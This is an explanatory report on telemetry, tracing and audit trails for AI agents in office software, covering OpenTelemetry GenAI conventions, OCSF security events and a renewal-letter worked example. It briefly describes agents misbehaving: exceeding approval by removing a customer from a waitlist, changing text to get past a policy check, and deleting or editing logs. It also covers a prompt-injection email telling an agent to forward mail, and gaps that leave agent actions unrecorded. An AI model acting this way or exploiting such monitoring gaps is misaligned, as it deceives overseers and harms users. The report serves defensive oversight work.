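# Telemetry and audit trails for AI agents in workplace software: telling normal from anomalous behaviour

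## AI agents at work and the records they leave

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Companies now run agents inside the programs their staff use every day, where the agents search mail, open documents, look up customer records and send messages, often with the permissions of the employee who asked for the work. These actions can leave records in every program the agent uses. Engineers use the records to find faults, security teams to spot misuse, and auditors to establish who did what. A record that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others, and agents make this problem worse because nobody specifies their steps in advance.

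### Agents, chatbots and scripts

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In its example of an expense claim, the agent transcribes the receipts from a business trip, categorises them and submits them through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it does not have the cap amount and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

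Office software has long used scripts to run multi-step tasks without a person at the keyboard. A script's steps are set before it runs, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it works. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes the AI pipelines of 2023 and 2024 as scripts with a model inside, in which the developer decided in advance the order of the steps, when to call the model and with what inputs, and what to do if a step failed. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that an agent may handle the same request with different tools in a different order each time, double back after a failure, or start other agents to do parts of the job. (Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs.) An engineer can therefore check a script's log against the script, but has no predefined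 list of steps to check an agent's log against.

The model reaches tools such as the mail server or the customer database only through a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. The harness passes each of the model's requests to the right tool and returns the result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the harness as the place where audit evidence is created or lost. Anthropic, which supplies models, reports that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives into sessions of agent activity. That leaves the organisation that runs the agent to assemble a full record.

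### A renewal letter in five tool calls

Suppose that an employee, Dana, asks an agent to prepare a renewal letter for one customer. A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the final result, and a tool call is a request by the agent to another program. In this run the agent makes five tool calls:

1. It searches Dana's mail for messages from the customer.
2. It opens the customer's account record.
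3. It opens the current contract.
4. It writes a draft of the letter.
5. After Dana approves the draft, it sends the letter.

Telemetry is data that a system emits about its own operation. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for such data, divides it into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line from the document store recording that a file opened at 10:42. A metric is a number that summarises a period, such as the count of tool calls in an hour. Logs appear almost everywhere in software, but a log line usually lacks context and may not be tied to any particular request.

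Spans and traces supply the context. A span records one timed operation, and a trace is the set of linked spans that describe a run. Dana's trace would have a root span for the whole run, from the request to the sent letter, and under it a span for each of the five tool calls, with fields described in a later section. Someone who finds the span for the contract can follow the links up to Dana's request and across to the draft that came next.

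In practice, the mail server, customer database and document store may each keep a log in its own format, whatever the harness does. Mishra and Sharad observe that a workflow can be hard to reconstruct even when each step is properly authorised and logged, because the formats do not match and other work runs through the same tools at the same time.

### A developer's trace and an audit trail

An audit trail is a complete, ordered and protected record of who did what, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from inception to result. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that the record should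 reveal any tampering and include human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, alongside technical events. They argue that tools for tracking AI development mostly serve developers and often leave such decisions out. For the renewal letter, the trail they describe would include Dana's approval, the version of the model in use that day and the person who cleared it for customer correspondence.

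A developer who wants to learn why drafting has become slow needs only a representative sample of runs, and storing traces costs money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide to keeping some traces and dropping the rest, states that in a high-volume system 1% of the data or less can often represent the remainder very accurately. With the simplest method, the software uses the trace's ID to decide at the start whether to keep it. At a sampling rate of 5%, Dana's run would have a 95% chance of leaving no trace. Another method is to wait until the run has finished and keep the traces that contain an error or took too long. This filter could still discard the record of a letter containing another customer's prices, because every tool call succeeded in the usual time. The guide lists regulation that prohibits dropping data among the reasons not to sample.

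Agents make it more tempting to discard log data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, and that much of this material is repetitive or useless for oversight.

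A complete record is of little use if someone, possibly the agent itself, can edit it. The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise operators to run agents where they have no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it.

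Tracing tools for agents do not obviously meet this standard. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of research on the subject, found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared. The systems may have these features anyway, but the survey reasonably concludes that a reader can trust such a trace only as far as they trust the party that holds it. An organisation can still build an audit trail from traces if it keeps every relevant one, adds the approvals and stores the whole record where the people and agents it describes cannot tamper with it.

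### Four questions about one line in a log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case similar to Dana's. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the same complaint arrives about the renewal letter, and the investigator has only one line from the document store, which records "file opened", a time, the name of the contract and Dana's account. The investigator wants to know what happened, who authorised it, why the agent did it, and whether it was normal.

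The log line shows what happened, at least for this one tool call, and comes close to what security standards usually require. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* page, which reproduces NIST's catalogue of controls for a US government cloud programme, lists the required contents of an audit record: the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. The list does not include the reason for the action. Logs can also omit basic facts. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database query but leaves out the search terms and the data returned. They measure separately whether an action appears in the record and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. If the log of Dana's mail search omits the search terms, nobody can tell whether the agent looked for one customer's messages or for everyone's.

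Authority is harder to establish. If the agent works through Dana's account, the line carries Dana's name whether Dana opened the contract by hand, asked for the renewal letter or asked for something else. Suppose Dana also asked the agent that morning to list all contracts that expire this quarter. Both tasks need the contract, but each is a separate delegation, the passing of authority to act from a person to an agent. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs and traces cannot in general show which delegation an action belonged to. If no field in the record depends on the delegation, assigning the action to a different delegation leaves every record unchanged, so the records are consistent with either assignment. (The worked example beside the proof is flawed because its two rival assignments pick out the same three events, but the proof does not need it.) A trace helps as long as each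 delegation produces one trace, but retries and helper agents can split a delegation across several. Mishra and Sharad propose writing the delegation into each record as the action happens.

Dana's approval of the draft is also part of the authority. Suppose the company requires an employee to approve every letter before it goes to a customer. Nian and colleagues distinguish three results of checking such a rule against a log. The agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the result is undecidable from the log. If the log has no field for approvals, the result is undecidable for every letter, however many other events the log contains. Missing steps cause a similar problem. In another version of their email case, a policy check blocks the agent's first attempt, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the customer query and the final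 email cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or was blocked and then changed the text to get around the policy.

The log line explains little about why the agent opened the contract. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* says of this kind of record that the entry captures the action, while the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a reason for it. The investigator would want Dana's request and whatever the agent had read before it acted, since a sentence in an email can redirect it. Content capture, which means recording the text of prompts, answers and tool inputs, preserves some of this material, but the material can be hard to interpret. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the step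 responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. The investigator also can't rely on repeating the run, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. Mishra and Sharad deliberately leave motive out of their scheme, so it would attribute an action to Dana's delegation even if a stranger's hidden instruction had prompted it.

A single log entry cannot show whether an agent's action was normal, because that depends on how the action compares with expected behaviour. Accessing one contract for one renewal looks ordinary, but accessing four hundred in an hour could mean theft or end-of-quarter work. Analysts need a baseline, a description of expected behaviour to compare new behaviour with, and an agent's baseline changes with its task. According to Help Net Security, a security team may first have to find out what the agent had to do,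 whose permissions it used, and how the action fitted the assignment. In a survey by Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, security staff disagreed about how well their organisations can judge whether an agent's behaviour is normal.

### Anomaly, violation, error and attack

An anomaly is a departure from the baseline and may be harmless. In the Abnormal AI report, a healthcare security leader described authorised users who sign in several times over three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Software that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users even though they are doing their normal work.

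A policy violation is a breach of a rule and can occur without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes beyond the permitted booking window and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted the booking but had not explicitly approved the removal, which the agent could not undo. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it.

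An error is a wrong result. Language models sometimes make up plausible details when they lack information, so Dana's agent might put an invented discount in the letter. The agent would still make the usual five tool calls in the usual order, and Dana, reading quickly, might approve the draft. Without content capture, the telemetry of that run could look just like that of a correct one.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to misuse the agent. The most common worry is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds a message telling it to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address. Dana's agent starts by searching Dana's mail, so anyone who can email Dana can attempt the same thing.

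One event can fall under several of these headings, and an attack may not look anomalous. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions run under a trusted identity.

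## How OpenTelemetry records an agent's run

OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as the merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. It lets an organisation switch telemetry analysis products without rewriting the software that emits the telemetry. It has had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). CNCF hosts the project, and graduation is its mark that a project is ready for widespread production use. The next section covers formats made for security records, such as OCSF and the Agent Control Standard.

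*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, points out that two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. One team might store the model's name under `model` and the other under `llm`, so a search for either would miss the other team's calls. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed names and meanings for the fields in each kind of span. The older conventions cover operations such as web requests and database queries. The conventions for generative AI, which are still in development, cover models, agents and tools.

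### Spans and fields

Instrumentation is the code that emits telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two agent spans for this code to create. A `create_agent` span records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service that hosts agents. Dana's company would have produced one when it first set up the renewal assistant, so that span would be in an earlier trace. An `invoke_agent` span covers one request to the agent from start to finish, and is the root of Dana's trace.

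OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span for each call to the model, usually with the operation name `chat`, and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The project has since defined more operations, including `invoke_workflow`, for a predetermined series of steps, and `plan`. Wang cautions that these spans do not expose a model's private reasoning and that they appear only if the agent's software emits them.

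Every field has one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must fill in a required field, and must fill in a conditionally required one when a stated condition holds. It should normally fill in a recommended field, and it leaves out an opt-in field unless someone turns it on. The table gives the levels in the spring 2026 text, with invented values for Dana's run. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model's text is counted.

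| Field | What it records | Level | Dana's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of operation | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Supplier of the model | Required on agent and model spans | `example_ai` |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Unique identifier of the agent | Conditional: if applicable | `agent_0412` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Name and version of the agent | Conditional: when available | `renewal-assistant`, `2.3` |
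| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conversation or session | Conditional: when available | `conv_7731` |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model requested | Conditional: if available | `example-large` |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended | `example-large-2026-09` |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens sent to and returned by the model | Recommended | 19,200 and 900 |
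| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool that the agent used | Recommended | `open_contract` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Inputs to the tool and what it returned | Opt-in | Absent |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text sent to and returned by the model | Opt-in | Absent |

These levels suit an engineer better than an auditor. The exact version of the model that answered matters to an audit trail, but the field for it is only recommended. The instrumentation infers the provider's name and may get it wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies. None of the fields for these spans identifies the employee who asked for the work.

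The `execute_tool` span also has no field for the agent or the conversation. An investigator who finds the span for the contract has to follow its link up to the `invoke_agent` span to learn which agent opened the file. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, requires its customers to include an agent name and a conversation ID on every agent span.

### The renewal letter as a tree

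Here is Dana's run as a trace, with invented times and values. Each line gives the span's name, start time and duration, and lines for model calls also give the tokens in and out. The agent connects to the company's contract store through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way to link agents to tools and data, so the store adds its own span.

```
trace 5b8e0c47d1f2493a8e6617c09ab3f52d

invoke_agent renewal-assistant             10:41:40  314 s
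├── chat example-large                     10:41:40    4 s   1,900 in    60 out
├── execute_tool search_mail               10:41:44    2 s
├── chat example-large                     10:41:46    5 s   7,400 in    55 out
├── execute_tool open_account              10:41:51    1 s
├── chat example-large                     10:41:52    8 s   8,600 in    50 out
├── execute_tool open_contract             10:42:00    1 s
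│   └── tools/call open_contract (server)  10:42:00   <1 s
├── chat example-large                     10:42:01   21 s  19,200 in   900 out
├── execute_tool write_draft               10:42:22    1 s
├── chat example-large                     10:42:23    3 s  20,200 in    45 out
├── execute_tool send_mail                 10:46:50    1 s
└── chat example-large                     10:46:51    3 s  20,300 in    70 out
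```

The five tool calls require six model calls. Before each tool call, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with a request for the next tool. The input grows at every turn because the harness adds the previous tool's result. A developer can see at once that the slow step is the 21-second model call in which the model composes the letter.

The trace shows nothing between 10:42:26 and 10:46:50. Dana read and approved the draft in that time, but there is no standard operation name for a person's approval. From the trace alone, an auditor could not tell whether Dana reviewed and approved the letter or the harness stalled and then sent it unapproved. The conventions allow custom operation names, so the company could add its own approval span to record who approved which draft.

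### Linking the work of several services

Every span carries the trace ID, its own ID and its parent's ID. Another service can add a span to the same trace only if the caller sends the trace ID and its own span's ID with the request. The caller's span then becomes the parent of the new one. Web services pass the two IDs in `traceparent`, a header standardized by the W3C. If the caller omits the header, the contract store starts a new trace, and nothing in the two records connects the agent's request with the work the store did.

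MCP messages sometimes travel through a pipe between two programs on one machine, where there are no web headers to carry the trace context. A Model Context Protocol project proposal, now final, documents a way to put the context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. It also fixes the names of the entries, because the programs' records would not link up if one developer wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix to it. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that the method works the same way over a local pipe and over the web.

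OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP build on this link. They place the server's span under the client's, as in Dana's tree, and add fields for the MCP method, the session and the protocol version. OpenTelemetry also lists a field for the address of a resource, such as the path of a PDF file, which could tell an investigator which document an agent read. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), instrumentation that finds an existing `execute_tool` span should add the MCP fields to it and not create a second span for the same call. (Greptime sells a database for telemetry.)

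These links depend on the software at both ends. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can attach trace context to outgoing calls, but it has to patch private parts of version 1 of the official `mcp` package to read that context on the server. Version 2 passes the context along without patches. A company with a mix of versions will have some traces that continue into its MCP servers and others that stop at the agent.

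The "file opened" line in the document store's ordinary log can be linked to Dana's trace only if the store also writes the trace ID into that line. A trace ID doesn't link separate runs. If Dana came back after lunch and asked for a warmer opening paragraph, that request would start a new trace, and the conversation ID would be the only standard field linking it to the first.

### Code, gateways and hooks

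The trace above is complete only if something recorded every step. A company can collect the data in the agent's code, at a gateway, or on the employee's machine, but collection at any one of these places misses some steps.

Code inside the agent can record the most structure, capturing the whole run as one span with every model call and tool call nested beneath it. Greptime shows that a single line of code turns on spans for model calls made with OpenAI's Python library. Tool calls are harder to record because developers often write their own tools, and OpenTelemetry asks them to add spans by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. If someone at Dana's company forgot to do this for `send_mail`, the trace would show a model call that ended in a request for the tool and then another model call, with no record that the email was sent.

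Each new agent framework also needs its own instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work involved: finding places in the code to attach to, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes so much engineering time that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the results. A further weakness for security is that the harness being monitored also produces the record of the run, so a modified or badly configured harness can leave things out.

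A gateway is a server through which an agent's model requests or tool calls must pass. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has one in public preview called Cortex AI Gateway. It writes an OpenTelemetry span for each model call and each MCP tool call that passes through it. The developer only has to point the agent at the gateway's address, so even a short script with no instrumentation leaves a record. Each span includes the authenticated user, and spans for tool calls also include a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. The gateway counts the tokens, so a client cannot misreport them. Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* describes a rival gateway that lets an administrator turn on logging once for every service behind it.

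Snowflake's claim that no client can opt out holds only for traffic that reaches the gateway. The gateway would not record a developer who calls a model with a personal key, or a tool that the harness runs on its own machine. In Dana's case, it would log the six model calls and the request to the contract store. If the harness contacts the mail server directly, the gateway would log neither the search nor the sending. With content capture on, it would still record the search results, because the harness passes them to the model in its next request. Snowflake also accepts spans from instrumented agents and places its own beneath them, which restores much of the missing structure.

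When Snowflake first compared its telemetry with the bills from model providers, it could not tie nearly 50% of the spending to any engineer, and called that spending "dark". The figure comes from promotional material for the gateway, which does not explain how Snowflake calculated it. Comparing logs with bills is still a sound method for any company, because a provider's bill is an independent count of model use, but tool calls often have no such bill.

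Hooks work on the employee's machine and let a program run someone else's code when an event occurs, such as just before the program executes a command. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* describes an open-source collector from Asymptote Labs that gathers records from coding agents and from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Beacon configures some agents, such as Claude Code, to send OpenTelemetry data to a collector on the same machine. For the code editor Cursor, it installs hooks that report prompts, commands, file edits and approval decisions where Cursor makes them available. Beacon converts all these records into one log format, and a company can forward the log to its security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers security logs and raises alerts. According to Daily Dose of DS's *Your Agent harness needs runtime security*, Beacon supports more than 23 agents.

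Beacon's reports of approvals would help with the gap in Dana's trace. But the public build omits process monitoring, shell history, most activity in browsers and online software, and any general record of which credentials a program used. If an agent starts a script, Beacon can record the command but not what the script then does. Beacon may have nothing to attach to on Dana's laptop if the assistant runs entirely inside an online mail suite.

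Hooks also depend on the events that each agent exposes. Elastic, which sells search and security software, built its own collector for Cursor and found only one event for reading a file, which fires before the read. Cursor pauses the action until the collector answers, so a slow or broken collector can hold up the employee's work. By default, Beacon writes its log to a file in the user's home directory, according to Daily Dose of DS, and an agent with that user's permissions could presumably edit it. Forwarding the log promptly to a SIEM gives the agent less time to do so.

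### Why the text is missing by default

Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, instrumentation should not record instructions, prompts or answers unless the user opts in. The stated reasons are storage costs, regulation, and the need to keep operational data and user data under different access rules. Anyone who can open a trace can read the text stored in it, but a developer investigating slow model calls doesn't need to read customers' letters.

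OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an early version of the conventions, was looser and allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and answers by default, as long as users could turn the capture off. Products still differ in how they handle this text. Snowflake has separate switches for telemetry and message content. Beacon records everything unless a company chooses a mode that omits or redacts the text.

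Suppose the complaint is that the renewal letter quoted another customer's prices. With default settings, the investigator has little beyond the tree above, which shows that the agent searched mail, opened an account and a contract, and sent one message. The trace omits the search terms, the contract number, the recipient and the letter's text. If an email in Dana's inbox contained a hidden instruction, the trace would omit that too.

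The model's input grew by 5,500 tokens after the mail search, which is weak evidence that the agent read a few messages rather than a whole mailbox. The token counts don't indicate whose mail it was.

As a compromise, a company could record the inputs to tools but not the conversation with the model, since the conventions treat these as separate fields. This would keep the search terms and the contract number, but also the full text of the letter, because the agent passes it to `write_draft` as an input. To remove the letter and keep the contract number, the company would have to filter the inputs tool by tool.

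For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, where it can have its own access rules, and putting only a reference to it on the span. The spring 2026 guidance had a "TODO" in place of a common way to write that reference. It also recommended uploading the text whether or not sampling keeps the span. A company could therefore still have the text of a letter after discarding the trace that showed how the agent came to write it.

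### Sampling and lost spans

Agent runs are awkward to sample because the important step may come late. A sampler that decides at the start of Dana's run must choose before the agent has picked any tools. At that point, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should supply the operation, provider, model and server address. A rule could keep every run that uses a certain model, but it could not identify the runs that will send mail.

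Deciding afterwards is better, because a rule can then keep any trace with a `send_mail` span. Samplers that do this generally wait a fixed time for a trace's spans to arrive. With a 30-second wait, the sampler would decide on Dana's run while the model was still composing the letter, more than four minutes before it went out. Runs that pause for human approval need a longer wait, and the sampler has to hold their spans in memory during that wait.

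Spans can also disappear by accident. Software normally sends a span only when its operation ends, and often in batches, so a crash can destroy the record of the step that caused it. A crash during Dana's run could leave the finished tool calls in storage without the root span. Since tool spans carry no agent ID, those records would no longer identify the agent. Long messages may also exceed the receiving system's size limit.

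The reference for Databricks' trace table lists a column that counts the links a span lost because of limits, but most missing data has no such marker. Snowflake's gateway fills in cached-token counts only intermittently, so Snowflake tells users to treat a missing value as unknown, not zero. The same caution applies to missing spans. An investigator who finds no `send_mail` span should check the mail server before concluding that the agent sent nothing.

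### Changing names and an unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry formed its working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group's first task was to define a standard set of fields for model calls, so that different libraries would report names, tokens and delays in the same way. Agents, MCP and content capture came later. Greptime's history shows changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41.

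Version 1.37 made the most disruptive changes. It renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also replaced the separate event for each message in a conversation with three fields that hold the messages, because long conversations produced too many events to search easily. Version 1.39 added the MCP conventions. Version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents running in the same program, and required each tool span's name to include the tool's name.

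OpenTelemetry told the makers of instrumentation at version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default so that existing systems wouldn't break. Users can switch to the new names with a setting. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and an alert that looks for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss the agent that still uses the old names.

Other software never used the standard names. A module for the Drupal website system reported fields such as `provider` and `model` under its own names. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes emitting both sets of names and removing the old ones in a later version. As of May 2026, Greptime considered the library for OpenAI's Python software the most mature. Volunteers maintained libraries for several other providers, and instrumentation for the agent frameworks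 LangGraph and CrewAI was still in progress.

On 5 May 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions so that they could develop at their own pace. It moved the definitions there in June, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The old pages now mark the generative AI fields as deprecated or moved, but these labels refer only to the fields' location.

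Reports from that summer differ on whether the conventions were finished. Shah (2026) wrote in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on 22 June that the working group had stabilised them that month. Wang found the new repository still marked "Development", with no official release as of 21 August.

The project's own pages support Wang. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* was labelled "Development" and promised an updated transition plan before the conventions became stable. Its replacement, *Moved*, directs readers to the new repository and announces no stable version. In late May that repository had 123 open issues, and its section for the schema address, which software uses to identify a version of the conventions, was empty. Shah's article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although version 1.37 had already replaced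 that field. Shah may have confused the conventions with OpenTelemetry as a whole, which CNCF described as a stable standard when the project graduated in May.

Field names can therefore still change, which matters more for an audit trail than for a developer's dashboard. A developer can easily update a query, but an auditor may have to read Dana's trace years later, after the names have changed several times. The company can prepare by storing the version of the conventions with each trace. Databricks' table has a column for the schema address and another for the name and version of the library that produced the span.

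## Security and government standards for agent records

An engineer can follow Dana's run through its trace, but a security team has to compare the agent's actions with other activity in the company, using records of sign-ins, downloads and blocked emails from other products. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, a guest article by the engineer Nikhil Mungel, describes an employee who logs in from San Francisco and two minutes later appears to open a cloud resource from New York. Each record looks ordinary alone, but together they suggest a stolen credential. Software can match the records only if the products that made them describe the user, time and place in comparable ways.

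The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for such records. Amazon's cloud company AWS and the log-search company Splunk announced it in August 2022, building on work from Symantec. The Linux Foundation, the open-source body that has hosted OCSF since November 2024, describes it as a set of data types, a dictionary of attributes and a taxonomy. The taxonomy sorts events into numbered classes, each with its own required fields, so a company can write one detection rule for a class and apply it to every product that uses the format. Without a shared format, engineers spend their time writing a separate parser for each tool, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. AWS sells services built on OCSF, but many of its competitors use the format too. VentureBeat lists products from Splunk, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike that can produce, convert or read OCSF data.

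### A tool call as a security event

The OCSF class that best fits a tool call is API Activity, number 6003, which covers requests from one program to another. Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, publishes the definition. Each event has an activity number: 1 for create, 2 for read, 3 for update, 4 for delete and 99 for other. The event's type number is the class number times 100 plus the activity number, so a read is 600302.

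OWASP, a software security non-profit, applies this class to agents in its Agent Observability Standard (AOS). Under the mapping in its *AOS tracing with OCSF*, the record of Dana's agent opening the contract would look roughly like this. The example uses invented values and omits several required fields.

```
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 1,
  "activity_name": "Agent Tool Use",
  "type_uid": 600301,
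  "actor": { "user": {
    "uid": "agent_0412", "name": "renewal-assistant",
    "type_id": 99, "type": "AI Agent" } },
  "api": {
    "service": { "name": "contract_store" },
    "operation": "tools/call" },
  "unmapped": { "aos": {
    "tool_call": { "name": "open_contract",
                   "arguments": { "contract": "C-2087" } },
    "context":   { "session": { "id": "conv_7731" },
                   "model": { "id": "example-large" } },
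    "step":      { "reasoning": "Letter needs current terms" } } }
}
```

The activity number is wrong for this event. Opening a contract is a read, but OWASP's examples always use 1, the number for creation, even for a query that only looks up a customer. If the agent opened four hundred contracts, detection rules based on this number would flag bulk creation instead of bulk reading.

The event records the agent as the user, so a SIEM that already counts actions per user can count the agent's actions from the first day. But the event does not include Dana's name. The agent's user type is 99, for "other", since the types that Tenzir lists are regular user, administrator, system account and service account. A rule to detect all AI agents therefore has to match the words "AI Agent", and will miss a product that writes "assistant" or "bot". Searching OCSF for "agent" does not help, because OCSF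 already uses the word for monitoring software such as backup and intrusion sensors, as shown in lmodel, a project that republishes the schema.

Most of the remaining detail goes under `unmapped`, which is for attributes that don't fit the schema and whose names depend on the source. Here it holds the tool's name, the contract number, the session, the model and the stated reason. A SIEM can store and search all of this, but each rule has to use OWASP's names. For example, a rule that flags runs in which an agent opens two customers' contracts would need the tool's arguments, and would fail on events from a product that puts them elsewhere. The security team would have to write a translation for each product, which OCSF is meant to make unnecessary.

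OWASP's examples put the same facts in different fields. In one, `api.operation` holds the general MCP method `tools/call`, as above. In another, it holds the tool's own name, and the session is in the description of the actor instead of under `unmapped`. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an overview marked as under development, gives the class as 3001, records the agent in a field for identity providers and puts the details under `aos_extensions`. OWASP could easily correct these inconsistencies, but developers tend to copy examples, and each version would need its own detection rule.

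The agent's software supplies the text in the `reasoning` field, which seems to explain why the agent opened the contract. The field could contain the same sentence even if a hidden instruction in an email had sent the agent to the contract.

A review of research on authorization offers a way to test how much of a tool call this mapping captures. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a tool call by seven elements:

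- the chain of people, organisations and programs whose authority lies behind it
- the operation
- the target
- the arguments
- the scope of what the person delegated
- the time and session
- evidence of where the information behind the action came from

Dana's event has standard fields for the operation, target and time, with the arguments and session under `unmapped`. It names the agent but omits Dana, the limits Dana set and the emails the agent had read. OWASP's example of one agent handing work to another does include the trace and span IDs, which would let an analyst move from the security event to the full OpenTelemetry trace. It also names both agents, but not the person they work for.

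### The AI fields in newer OCSF releases

OCSF has since added dedicated fields in version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, through an AI profile called `ai_operation`. Tenzir explains that a profile is an optional set of attributes that a product can add to supported event classes. According to lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, this one works with API Activity and with the classes for databases and running programs. The profile contains two objects, `ai_model` for the model and `message_context` for the exchange.

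Tenzir's *message context* includes a session identifier, token counts and a numbered role. Users, assistants, tools, agents, orchestrators (which coordinate other agents or tools) and information retrievers each have a separate role number. Dana's agent could now have role number 4, which a rule can match more reliably than a phrase. The model and the conversation ID would also move out of `unmapped`.

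Mungel suggests that a sudden rise in tokens could mean someone fed a support bot a long hidden prompt, or that the bot retrieved too much data. A long contract could cause the same increase, so an analyst would treat the rise as a reason to look at the run.

The AI profile has no field for the arguments of a tool call, the person who delegated the task, the limits on that delegation or a human approval. It therefore describes Dana's run better but still does not show who authorised it. Both objects are optional, so an event can follow the schema and contain neither. OWASP's examples give their schema version as 1.0.0, which the Linux Foundation dates to September 2023, long before these fields existed.

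Security vendors have also built their own schemas. Google Cloud's *Ai* describes a separate object for an AI system involved in an event, such as an autonomous agent that performed an action. The object holds a session ID, a type and a list of owners, although an agent's owner may not be the person who requested the task. Microsoft has an agent-event schema for Sentinel, its SIEM. A company that used both products would have to translate between the two schemas.

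OCSF's adoption is easier to show for ordinary security records than for agents' steps. For example, LangChain's *Get audit logs* shows that LangSmith, a platform for developing and monitoring agents, returns a customer organisation's audit records as OCSF API Activity. Those records are separate from the traces of agents' runs.

### The Agent Control Standard

A check that stops a forbidden email from going out is more useful than a record of the email. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), launched in May 2026, combines such checks with records. Its launch announcement describes three layers, called Instrument, Trace and Inspect.

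The Instrument layer adds hooks at points such as receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory or starting another agent. Before the agent acts, the hook sends the proposed action to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which applies the company's policies and returns a verdict of allow, deny or modify. In Dana's case, the Guardian Agent could deny `send_mail` until it had a record of Dana's approval. In an example of modification from OWASP's overview of AOS, the agent requests every field in a customer table, and the Guardian Agent changes the query to return only the IDs and names of up to 100 customers.

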